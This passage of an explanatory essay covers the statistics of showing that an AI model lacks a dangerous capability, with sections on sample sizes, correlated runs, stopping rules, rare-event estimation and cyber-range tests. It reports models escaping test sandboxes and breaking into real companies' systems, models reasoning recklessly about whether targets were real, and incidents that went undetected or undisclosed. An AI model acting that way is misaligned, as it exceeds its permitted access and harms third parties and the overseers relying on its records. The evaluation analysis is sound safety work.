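In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini deny that they meant to set a fixed numerical limit. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible. But once a test is long enough, other doubts matter more, such as whether the testing equipment works and whether the check for failures can be trusted.

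The clean-record model has the same weakness. In the invented example, suppose there is a 10% chance that the logging doesn't work at all. A capable model then has at least a 10% chance of a clean record, no matter how many people attack networks with it. A clean record therefore can't lower the probability that the model is capable from 20% to less than about 2.4%.

### Intrusions that nobody noticed

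Anthropic's disclosures in 2026 are a real case of harm missing from the record. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine on a network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and its September follow-up, the events run as follows:

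- In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems during a test.
- From April, three other models did the same in separate exercises. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database of several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.
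- On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.
- On 23 July, Anthropic responded by starting a review of 141,006 test runs. It had found the three later incidents by the next day, and it published them on 30 July.
- In August, while gathering transcripts for an outside investigation by METR, Anthropic discovered the January incident, which it disclosed on 9 September.

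On 20 July, about six months after the first intrusion, Anthropic's record still showed none. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not detected anything either. The transcripts contained the evidence, but a light inspection would probably have missed it. Only six of the 141,006 runs contained one of the three intrusions, so an auditor who read a thousand runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing one.

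METR published its review of Opus 4.6 in March, two months after the January intrusion, which was still unknown. Its remark about weeks without major incidents remains accurate, because it referred to public deployment and the intrusion happened in a test. But METR was assessing whether the model might misbehave, and the intrusion was evidence that an early version had. METR had already noticed some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment missed, and suspected there was more.

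Anthropic's first search missed the January case because it relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent overlooked a set of them. The office of US Representative Casar complained that Anthropic had not fully answered whether it could confirm that the three incidents were the only ones, which they were not.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is much better evidence than the absence of reports before July, but four incidents are a small test of a search method, and the people who designed the search already knew what those four looked like. By the reasoning behind the zero-success bound, a method that catches only 47% of such incidents would still catch all four about 5% of the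 time.

Outsiders see even less than the developer does. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, a Reuters story, mentions that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites, and that OpenAI chose not to disclose this until Reuters reported it. For someone who relies on public information, *d* has to include the chance that the company discloses an incident.

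In a security update of 31 August, METR (2026) wrote that it had made an initial scan of its evaluations and currently had no evidence of agents hacking third parties in them. This short statement is careful because it makes clear that the search was preliminary and that the conclusion might change. To judge how much the scan proves, a reader would also need to know how many runs it covered and how many known intrusions it would have caught.

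### Harm below the threshold

An observed harm does not always prove that a model has crossed a capability threshold. In the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, the models got in by basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords and pages that required no login, and did not find or exploit any complex vulnerabilities. The intrusions prove that the models could break into poorly protected systems without human help. That sets a lower bound on their capability, but it is well short of, say, a threshold for breaking into well-defended networks. Some of these models may have been capable of that too, but showing it would require other evidence.

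The harm also depended on the test conditions. The models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public products, and Anthropic found that the filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three attacks. In July, the company described the incidents as closer to operational failures than failures of the models' values. It withdrew that explanation in September, after concluding that the models had been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way about whether their targets were real. The correction is important for judging the models' propensity, but it did not change how much hacking skill the incidents had demonstrated.

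Deliberate misuse also raises the question of how much the model added to what people could have done anyway. An attacker who used Claude to write an email they could easily have written themselves did real harm with very little uplift. That question matters for thresholds such as CB-1, which concern how much a model helps.

Many attempts can also lead to recorded harm even when a model is below the threshold. If a million people try something and one in 100,000 succeeds, about ten harms will occur, although any particular attacker is almost certain to fail. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a model below the threshold has a 30% chance of causing some recorded harm over a year and a model above it has a 70% chance. Recorded harm then raises the probability that the model is above the threshold from an initial 20% to about 37%. The evaluator should investigate, but the model is still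 more likely to be below the threshold.

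## How many failed attempts are enough

In a test, the evaluator makes the attempts and can count them, whereas someone judging a record of use has to guess how many people seriously tried to do harm. With that count, the evaluator can argue for claim 3, that the model's success rate under this procedure is below a stated figure.

In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat a claim that a capability is absent as a one-sided hypothesis test. The evaluator chooses a success rate that would be worrying, $p_0$, and tries to reject the hypothesis that the model's true rate, $p$, is at least that high. By the zero-success bound, this takes 299 trials without a success for a $p_0$ of 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%.

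Kaur compared eight public test suites with these figures. Seven have the 299 prompts needed to detect a 1% rate of harmful answers, but none has enough to detect a 0.1% rate. A model that gave a harmful answer to one prompt in a thousand would have a 59% chance of giving none on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests.

Kaur also shows how to derive a standard of evidence from how bad each mistake would be, instead of the conventional 95%. Suppose a regulator thinks a model's rate is equally likely to be 1%, which would be unsafe, or 0.5%, which would be acceptable. If releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay, the regulator should want odds of a hundred to one that the rate is 0.5% before allowing release, which takes 915 clean trials.

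### Power, and what one success changes

*Statistical power* is the probability that a test will support a conclusion when that conclusion is true. Here, it is the chance of clearing a model whose rate is below $p_0$. If $p_0$ is 1%, a test with fewer than 299 trials has zero power, because even if the model fails every trial, there are too few to show that its rate is below 1%. With exactly 299 trials, a model with a true rate of 0.01% passes 97% of the time, but one with a rate of 0.1% passes only 74% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.5% only 22%. Test strength instead concerns whether the test would reveal the capability in a model that has it.

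Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations reporting no dangerous capability were underpowered at the threshold rates their policy claims implied. Critics could dispute which rate a policy claim implies, but an evaluator can prevent this by stating the rate, $p_0$.

One success in 299 trials raises the upper bound on the rate from just under 1% to about 1.6%. An evaluator who wants to allow for one success and still show a rate below 1% needs 473 trials, and has to choose that number in advance. Suppose the evaluator plans 299 trials, sees one success, and only then decides to run another 174. A model with a rate of exactly 1% now has two chances to pass, and passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) warns more generally that if someone inspects accumulating data several times, the data may meet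 the threshold at one of those inspections by chance.

The success also sets a lower bound of about 0.017% on the rate. Whether a rate that low matters depends on how many times an attacker can try.

### How often an attacker can try again

In the invented example, suppose that one run costs $20. The small group's $10,000 then buys 500 runs. If each run succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $r$ runs is

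$$1-(1-p)^r.$$

| Invented case: success rate per run | Chance of at least one success in 500 runs |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 39% |
| 0.01% | just under 5% |

The evaluator wants to claim that the group would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding even once, so the relevant $p_0$ is about 0.01%. Showing that the rate is that low takes about 29,200 independent trials without a success, which would cost $584,000. A single success in 299 trials would refute the claim, because even if the success rate were at its lower bound of 0.017%, the group would have an 8% chance of succeeding at least once.

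The evaluator always needs far more attempts than the attacker. To show with 95% confidence that $r$ attempts have under a 5% chance of any success, the number of clean trials has to be

$$n = r\,\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} \approx 58\,r.$$

A weaker claim requires far fewer trials. If the evaluator only wants to show that the group is more likely to fail than to succeed, about 4.3 trials per attempt are enough, or 2,161 in this example. But if an attacker can make a million attempts, counting failures is impractical under either standard.

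Retrying helps attackers more if they can recognise a success and lose little when they fail. Someone who practises on a copy of a program can tell at once whether the attack worked, and loses only the cost of the run if it did not. A failed attack on a live network may alert the defenders, who then fix the vulnerability. Someone who asks 500 times for a method of making a pathogen gets 500 methods, and only laboratory tests can show which ones work. If they can test only five, they effectively have five attempts, and a 1% success rate gives them about a 5% chance of finding a working method.

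Retries against one target may also all fail for the same reason. Suppose a model can always break into one network in a hundred and never into the others. Its average success rate is 1%, but an attacker who tries 500 times to enter one particular network still has only a 1% chance, while an attacker who tries 500 different networks has a 99% chance of entering at least one. The hypothetical evaluator's claim covers a break-in at even one company, so it has to account for attackers who can try many networks.

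Very low rates do occur in real models, at least for compliance with harmful requests. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 such requests, without tricks to get round their safety training. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose its most probable next token. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. These figures measure propensity, not capability, but they show how little one answer per request reveals about a persistent user's chances of getting a harmful answer.

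### Why 300 runs are not 300 independent trials

The hypothetical evaluator ran each of ten tasks thirty times. If the model cannot do a task at all, a second failure on it adds little information and a thirtieth adds almost none. The *within-task correlation*, ρ, measures this redundancy as the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks. When ρ is 0, two runs on the same task agree no more often than two runs on different tasks, and when ρ is 1, runs on the same task always agree.

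The usual correction, which Kaur recommends as a first approximation, divides the number of runs by the *design effect*. For $n$ runs with $m$ runs on each task, the effective number of independent trials is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

With ρ at 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.5 = 15.5, so the 300 runs provide about as much information as 19 independent trials. The upper bound on the success rate rises from 1% to about 14%.

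More runs on the same tasks would hardly help. As $m$ grows, each task approaches the value of 1/ρ independent trials, or two here, so even a thousand runs on each of the ten tasks would be worth at most 20 trials. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) derives the same ceiling for ratings by people and shows that once judgments overlap enough, no number of them reaches the required precision.

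Kaur warns that putting an effective sample size into the zero-success formula is only a rule of thumb. The more principled method is a *beta-binomial* model, in which each task has its own success rate and the rates follow a smooth curve called a beta distribution. In the invented example, this model gives a bound of about 7%. But the correlation alone does not determine the bound. If most tasks are impossible for the AI and it solves the rest 57% of the time, the correlation can be the same and the bound about 15%.

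| Invented case: assumption about the 300 runs | Upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| All runs are independent | 1% |
| ρ = 0.5, task rates follow a beta distribution | 7% |
| ρ = 0.5, design effect | 14% |
| ρ = 0.5, tasks are either impossible or solved 57% of the time | 15% |
| All runs on a task have the same outcome | 26% |

The last row is the most cautious because it treats each task as a single trial. Its figure holds for any correlation, provided the tasks are a random sample of those the claim covers. An evaluator without a good estimate of the correlation can report this figure.

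The evaluator cannot calculate ρ from the 300 failures. When every attempt fails, the results don't vary between tasks or within them, so the formula divides zero by zero. The evaluator has to estimate ρ from other data, such as results from easier tasks of the same type or from a stronger model that sometimes succeeds.

A correlation of 0.5 is a reasonable guess, given published figures for AI agents. *ClawsBench* (2026), which tests agents on office work, found a correlation of 0.48 in a pilot. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran most of their models 64 times per question on two sets of research questions, GAIA and FRAMES. The correlations ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA and from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES. With the design effect, the hypothetical evaluator's bound would be about 9% at a correlation of 0.30 and about 21% at 0.77.

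GPT-4o had the lowest of those correlations on GAIA's hardest questions, where it answered only 6.6% correctly. GPT-5 answered 44% of the same questions correctly and had a correlation of 0.63. An evaluator who uses a stronger model's correlation for a weak model may therefore overestimate it. That would err on the side of caution, but this comparison covers only two models.

When the number of runs is fixed, it is better to add tasks than to repeat the same ones. Mustahsan and colleagues report that, when tasks differ greatly in difficulty, dividing 400 runs evenly among 100 tasks gives a standard error 68% lower than dividing them among ten. If the invented evaluator had run 300 different tasks once each, the correlation between runs of the same task would not have mattered. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, by Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, studies when results from a limited set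 of tests can support a guarantee about a whole family of tasks. It shows that if the guarantee has to hold in several environments at once, the number of tests required depends on a measure of how much the environments differ.

Published reports often leave out the information readers need to make this correction. Kaur's example is the document Anthropic published with Claude 2. It reports that the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts, but Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt. Readers can therefore calculate the share of prompts affected but not the share of responses, which is what users would encounter. For one of the four prompts, about half the sampled responses were affected, so the responses were clearly not independent.

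Red teaming should be counted in campaigns rather than single attempts. Kaur counts a hundred attempts by one expert, each building on the last, as one trial. An independent repeat starts again with a different person or random seed and uses nothing from the first campaign. One campaign can still provide strong evidence. Suppose it would find harmful behaviour in 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it finds none, that is as much evidence that the model is acceptable as about 4,400 prompts with no harmful response would be that the harm rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%.

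### Stopping early and testing several capabilities

Long runs are expensive, so evaluators want to stop as soon as they have enough evidence. A *sequential test* lets them check after every trial without raising the error rate, because the rule for stopping allows for the repeated checks. *Sequential Test for Practical Significance* (2025) describes the classic version, which Abraham Wald published in 1945. The evaluator chooses a worrying rate $p_0$ and a harmless rate $p_1$. After $n$ trials with $k$ successes, the ratio

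$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^{n-k}\left(\frac{p_1}{p_0}\right)^{k}$$

expresses how much better the harmless rate explains the results. The evaluator stops when the ratio crosses an upper or a lower limit, and otherwise runs another trial.

In an invented example, $p_0$ is 1% and $p_1$ is 0.1%. The evaluator clears the model if the ratio reaches 20 and declines to clear it if the ratio falls to 0.2. These thresholds keep the chance of wrongly clearing a model at $p_0$ to at most 5%, and the chance of failing to clear one at $p_1$ to at most 20%. Each failure raises the ratio by about 0.9%, and each success divides it by ten. A success in the first 77 trials ends the test without clearing the model, while a first success after that adds about 254 to the number of failures needed to pass. A model that never succeeds passes after 332 trials, 30% fewer than the 473 that a test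 of fixed length would need to meet the same error limits.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report average savings of up to 40% when the capability is absent. The savings come from skipping the extra trials that a fixed plan includes in case there is a success. But no stopping rule can show with 95% confidence that a model's success rate is below 1% after fewer than 299 independent trials, all of them failures. A model with a rate of exactly 1% would produce a shorter run of failures more than 5% of the time, and the rule would wrongly clear it.

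Other stopping rules aim instead for a precise estimate. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has released optstop, a program that stops an evaluation when the range of plausible scores is narrow enough or has stopped shrinking. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) tested it in nine settings, where it would have avoided 57% to 97% of the planned trials with almost no change in the scores.

AISI's *Optimal stopping* warns that stopping early is most dangerous when a model rarely succeeds, since a single success may be what the test is meant to find. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, the program requires more data by treating the uncertainty range as five times as wide as it is. None of the nine settings triggered this safeguard, because the lowest success rate was about 5%, but Pilditch also tested it separately. The target in those settings was a range five percentage points wide,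 so with the safeguard the actual range would have to be narrower than one point. That limit is still a hundred times the 0.01% that the hypothetical evaluator needs to rule out. For a null result, the evaluator should base the stopping rule on $p_0$.

A developer that tests many capabilities has more opportunities to clear one wrongly. If ten dangerous capabilities each have a success rate of exactly 1% and the evaluator runs 299 independent trials on each, the chance of wrongly clearing at least one is about 40%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi provide two corrections. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% error by the number of capabilities, which raises the requirement for each of the ten from 299 clean trials to 528. The Simes correction ranks the results and compares them with graded limits, which makes it less strict than Bonferroni.

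A developer that reports individually which of ten capabilities it has cleared needs a correction for multiple tests to keep the chance of any false clearance at 5%. It doesn't need the correction if it claims only that all ten are below the threshold, and makes no claim if any of them isn't cleared. That claim can be wrong only if a test misses a capability that is above the threshold, and each test already limits the chance of that to 5%.

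### Estimating rates too low to observe

Nobody is likely to pay for 29,200 long hacking runs, so methods that estimate very low rates from small samples would be valuable. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that a model that did not write a dangerous answer may still have had a small probability of writing it, and that this probability varies from prompt to prompt.

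They measure this probability, $p$, for each prompt in a small test set and convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*). Among the riskiest prompts, the logarithm of the share that exceeds a given score falls roughly along a straight line:

$$\log \Pr(\text{score} > \psi) \approx a\psi + b.$$

The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it to estimate the risk of the worst prompt in a much larger set. In tests on instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances, they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000. For misuse, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings for the worst prompt, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the scores.

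Jones and colleagues also found that the total risk could be high even when no single prompt was likely to work, because many small probabilities add up. They assumed in their forecasts that future prompts would resemble those in the test. They did not study attackers who adapt to the model, as the invented group would with its $10,000.

Angell and colleagues use *importance sampling*. They alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from the altered version, and correct for the alteration. If the altered model was a thousand times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a success. With $q$ for the altered model's probability of writing answer $x_i$ and $h$ equal to 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate from $k$ samples is

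$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i).$$

One method can estimate a harmful-answer rate of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples. At that rate, ordinary sampling would produce no harmful answers in 500 attempts about 95% of the time. The method requires the model's weights, which many outside evaluators do not have.

Newer methods try to make such estimates more reliable or produce them with less computation. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) also samples from a model that is more likely to fail and corrects for the difference. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model. It uses the model's internal state to identify partly written answers that look likely to end in the rare event, and keeps shifting computation towards them.

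An estimate of zero from one of these methods can itself be a null result. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that a method that searches for inputs triggering a rare output often finds none for the rarest outputs. It then estimates the probability as zero, even though the true probability is above zero.

For hacking and other long tasks, these methods are promising but unproven. Angell and colleagues tested only single replies from models that do not reason at length before answering. They give a formula for longer conversations but did not try it. The correction multiplies together one ratio for each token the model writes, so over a run of 2 million tokens, small differences between the two models could compound until a few runs dominated the estimate. Another difficulty is that altering a model can release an answer that safety training suppressed,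 but may not make a model that cannot hack any better at hacking.

### What more runs cannot cover

Small changes to the procedure can greatly change the success rate. Angell and colleagues asked another model to reword their harmful requests without trying to defeat the safety training. The model Phi-4 had an estimated chance of about one in a million of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but the chance was 19% for one rewording of it. Even after a million failed attempts with the original wording, a tester would not have known how likely the reworded question was to succeed.

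Runs can also share a cause of failure across every task. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, cautions that trials may be correlated because they use the same set-up or operators. All 300 runs in the invented example used the same software. Suppose that software stopped any command after ten minutes, and every attack the model might have managed needed an hour of password guessing. Every run would fail. The correction for correlation within tasks would not reveal the problem, and neither would running 300 new tasks on the same software.

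Barnett and Thiergart object that a better procedure might succeed where this one failed, and repeating the same procedure, however many times, can't rule that out. If the model would succeed half the time without the ten-minute limit, an evaluator who kept the limit could spend $584,000 on 29,200 runs and still see only failures.

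## Choosing tests that could have found the capability

With the ten-minute limit, the hypothetical evaluator would have seen only failures whether or not the model could hack. The philosopher Deborah Mayo built a theory of evidence around this problem, most fully in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018). She argues that a result supports a claim only if the claim has passed a *severe test*, one that would probably have come out differently if the claim were false. So a null result supports the claim that a model lacks a capability only to the extent that a model with that capability would have been likely to succeed.

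The same test can be severe for one claim and not for another. If 300 independent runs all fail, the claim that the success rate is below 1% has passed a severe test, because a model with a rate of 1% would have succeeded at least once about 95% of the time. A model with a rate of 0.1% would have done so only about 26% of the time, so the same runs are only a weak test of the claim that the rate is below 0.1%.

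The Bayesian version uses the same ratio as the clean-record calculation: the probability of the result if the model has the capability, divided by its probability if the model lacks it. Statisticians call this the *likelihood ratio*. If *S* is the test strength and a model without the capability always fails, then

$$\frac{P(\text{null}\mid\text{capable})}{P(\text{null}\mid\text{not capable})} = 1-S.$$

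The evaluator multiplies the earlier odds by this ratio to get the new odds. In a hypothetical case, the evaluator starts with a 20% probability that the model is capable, or odds of one to four. A null result lowers the probability to about 2.4% if the test has a strength of 0.9, but only to about 17% if the strength is 0.2. Under the ten-minute limit, the strength is zero, so the probability stays at 20%.

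Mayo does not accept that evidence should be assessed using prior probabilities like these. An evaluator who began by thinking a model had only a 2% chance of having the capability can run a worthless test and still sincerely report that the model probably lacks it. Mayo would answer that nobody has tested the claim. A good report separates the evaluator's prior belief from the evidence the test provided, so that readers can see how much of the conclusion came from that belief.

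### What failing a proxy task implies

The strength of a test depends heavily on how the proxy task relates to the real one. A null result is the strongest evidence when the proxy is a necessary step in the real task and easier than the whole. Nobody can grow a virus in cells without keeping the cells alive, so a person who can't keep them alive can't grow the virus. Failing a proxy that is harder than the real task is much weaker evidence, since a burglar who can't open a bank vault may still be able to open most front doors.

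| How the proxy relates to the dangerous task | If the model fails | If the model succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| A necessary step, easier than the whole | Strong evidence that it can't do the whole | Little evidence, since it may lack the other steps |
| Similar in kind and difficulty | Fairly strong evidence, if the elicitation was good | Fairly strong evidence that it can |
| Similar in kind but harder | Weak evidence | Strong evidence that it can |

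Tests that are good at ruling out a capability are therefore usually bad at proving that a model has it, and vice versa. An evaluator who hopes to rule out a capability should start by testing easy steps that the capability requires. As models improve, they pass more of these tests, and the evaluator has to use harder ones, where failure is weaker evidence that the capability is absent.

A model that fails one step of an attack may still succeed if there is a way around that step. Attacks also usually have several stages, and a model that gets stuck early is never tested on the later ones. This happened when AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on Cooling Tower, a simulated attack involving industrial control equipment. The model got stuck in the ordinary computer network, so the test revealed little about its skill with industrial controls. An attacker who already had a way through the network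 would care only about that skill. A newer version of the model later completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, according to CyberScoop. Evaluators can reduce this uncertainty by also starting the model at each later stage.

A test can also be too easy for the model. OpenAI reports that its GPT-6 Astra model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar games. These scores show that the model can do what the tests require, but not whether it would meet a higher threshold.

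Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* shows how this affects comparisons between models. Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI, gave short hacking tasks to GPT-6 Astra and to an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. On simulated network attacks, Astra averaged 100% and Sol 94%, which leaves almost no room for a difference to appear. Neither model solved any of the company's Elite challenges, the hardest in another set called FrontierCyber, so those scores could also hide a difference. On tasks about avoiding detection, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. Either model could have scored much higher than the other on these tasks, so the small gap is better evidence that the two were similar.

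Sometimes an evaluator can't tell how a proxy relates to the real danger. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 classed the company's test for harmful manipulation as inconclusive. Manipulation is hard to test because a real manipulator may work on one person for weeks, for high stakes, and researchers can't ethically do that to volunteers. If a model fails to sway people in a short, harmless exercise, it may be a poor manipulator or the exercise may have been too mild. "No evidence of dangerous manipulation" would be true of such a result, but many readers would take it to mean that the model was below the threshold. "Inconclusive" is the better label because the result should leave their estimate roughly where it was.

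### Spreading tests across difficulty

Since one test is rarely both easy enough to rule a capability out and hard enough to prove it, evaluators use several. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, offer a theoretical model of how to spread them. They put all dangerous capability on a single scale, which in their illustrations runs from 0 to 10. At each level *u*, a detection rate *r*(*u*) describes how well the tests cover that level. If the model's true level is $y_t$, the chance that the tests find nothing above some lower level *y* is

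$$\exp\left(-\int_{y}^{y_t} r(u)\,du\right).$$

The integral adds up the coverage between the level of concern and the model's true level. More coverage in that range lowers the chance that the tests will miss the dangerous capability, much as more attempts at misuse lowered the chance of a clean record in the earlier formula.

Suppose the threshold is at level 5 and the detection rate is 0.5 everywhere. A model at level 10 goes undetected with probability $e^{-2.5}$, or about 8%. If the rate instead drops to 0.1 above level 6, perhaps because the evaluators couldn't afford to build harder tests, the coverage falls to 0.9 (0.5 from the first level above the threshold and 0.4 from the other four), and the chance of missing the model rises to about 41%. A second group of evaluators has four times the detection rate up to level 6, but its rate also drops to 0.1 above that level. It misses the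 model only about 9% of the time, because it tested thoroughly just above the threshold. If the threshold lies beyond the drop, both groups miss the crossing more than 80% of the time.

Bova and colleagues find that evaluators who put all their effort into the hardest tests lose track of progress below the threshold, and may have little warning before a model crosses it. They recommend balancing tests near the level of the current best models with tests for more severe dangers.

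The formula also supports using a safety margin. A model at level 5 has no coverage between its level and the threshold, so tests that count only successes above level 5 will always miss it. If the developer instead acts on any success above level 3, the chance of missing that model falls to 37% at a detection rate of 0.5, and to about 2% at a rate of 2.

These numbers are illustrations, and real capabilities can't all be measured on one scale. For example, a model may be excellent at finding software flaws and poor at avoiding detection. Bova and colleagues also assume that a model never passes a test above its true level, and they estimate only a lower bound on the danger. I would not use the formula to calculate the strength of a real set of tests, but it shows where a gap in the tests matters most.

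### The Zero Energy test

Placing a test on a scale of difficulty takes judgment, and even experienced evaluators misjudge it. AISI spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two models had. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said in a remark that appears in Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. (A *cyber range* is a simulated network on which people or models can practise attacks.)

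Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on cyber security, helped review the design. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* gives the details. The network has three separately administered parts, for corporate work, management and research. Its protections include a dedicated computer for the most powerful administrator accounts, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that monitors each machine for attacks.

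Each model started on a machine with network access but no login for the company's systems. It had to take control of the Windows computers in the research part by recovering a scrambled form of the main administrator's password. AISI gave it only that objective. Designers of cyber ranges often plant a series of weaknesses for the attacker to find, as AISI had in an easier range called The Last Ones. AISI planted none in Zero Energy, so a model had to discover a route that AISI didn't know about.

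| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault. The reasoning behind the zero-success bound also applies when every run succeeds. Twelve successes out of twelve imply, with 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 78% under the same conditions, and eleven out of eleven imply at least 76%. Both models also did original research, forming hypotheses about the protected services, designing experiments to test them and building their own tools.

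Those conditions favoured the attacker in several ways. Most importantly, a fault in the simulated router let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the machines on the outside. AISI had meant that break-in to be part of the task. The successes therefore show what the models can do once they have a foothold, but not how often they would have gained one. AISI plans to correct the fault and to run separate tests in which the models start with and without a foothold.

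The network also had no security team, human or AI, to watch for intruders or respond to them, although its protective software ran automatically. A typical successful run took 15 hours or more, which would have given a real team time to notice. AISI switched off a group of Windows protections for stored login secrets because they didn't work well on simulated machines, and this may have made it easier to complete a task whose goal was to get a password. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the NCSC says that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, and that it is no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

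But the successes still set a lower bound on what the models can do, although a high one. AISI suspects that the models can do more than it saw, since better software, a larger budget or a human helper might improve the results. Haigh also notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

### What GPT-5.6 Sol's failures showed

If AISI had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol, Sol's failures would have been very hard to interpret. There was no planted route, so there might have been no route at all, or a fault in the software connecting the model to the network might have made success impossible. The Astra models ruled out both explanations by succeeding every time. They were a *positive control*, a case in which a working test should give a positive result. Sol's failures are therefore good evidence that it was much worse than the Astra models at this task in this set-up.

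Sol's failures don't establish that it could never succeed. By the zero-success bound, a dozen failures, for example, would be compatible with a success rate of up to 22%. The software may also have suited the newer models better, and a positive control can't reveal an elicitation gap that affects only one model. It is also hard to tell how close Sol came. On a range with planted steps, evaluators can count how many a model completed, but they had no list of steps for Zero Energy.

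How much Sol's failures on Zero Energy matter depends on the claim. They are weak evidence that Sol couldn't break into ordinary companies, because Zero Energy is probably harder than many of those companies' networks. Anyone who relied on Zero Energy alone would also have badly underestimated Sol, since other tests gave direct evidence of danger. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Sol found and exploited serious, previously unknown flaws in several real systems. Sol also solved 7 of 11 long attack scenarios, though only 19 of 197 challenges in FrontierCyber.

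The argument reverses when the threshold is much higher. OpenAI calls a model's hacking ability Critical if, among other possibilities, the model can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. It rated Sol one level lower, at High, and said before releasing GPT-6 Astra that it could not rule out Critical for that model. Zero Energy is easier than what the Critical threshold describes, because a real target at that level would probably have defenders and fewer protections switched off. Sol's failures on it are therefore fairly strong evidence that Sol was below Critical. The lack of defenders makes these failures more informative, though it makes the Astra models' successes less impressive. The faulty router has the same effect if it was also in place for Sol's runs.

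The invented evaluator has no positive control for its ten hacking tasks. It could ask people with ordinary training in network security to try them. If they solved most of the tasks, this would show that the tasks were possible and not far harder than the attacks in question. But people wouldn't use the same software as the model, so this check wouldn't reveal the ten-minute limit. To detect the limit, the evaluator could run a stronger model in the identical set-up, or add a few tasks that need a long-running command but are easy enough that the model should certainly be able to do them.

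### A trial with laboratory novices

For biological weapons, the threshold may concern how much a model helps people, in which case the test needs human participants. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe the largest published randomised trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet.

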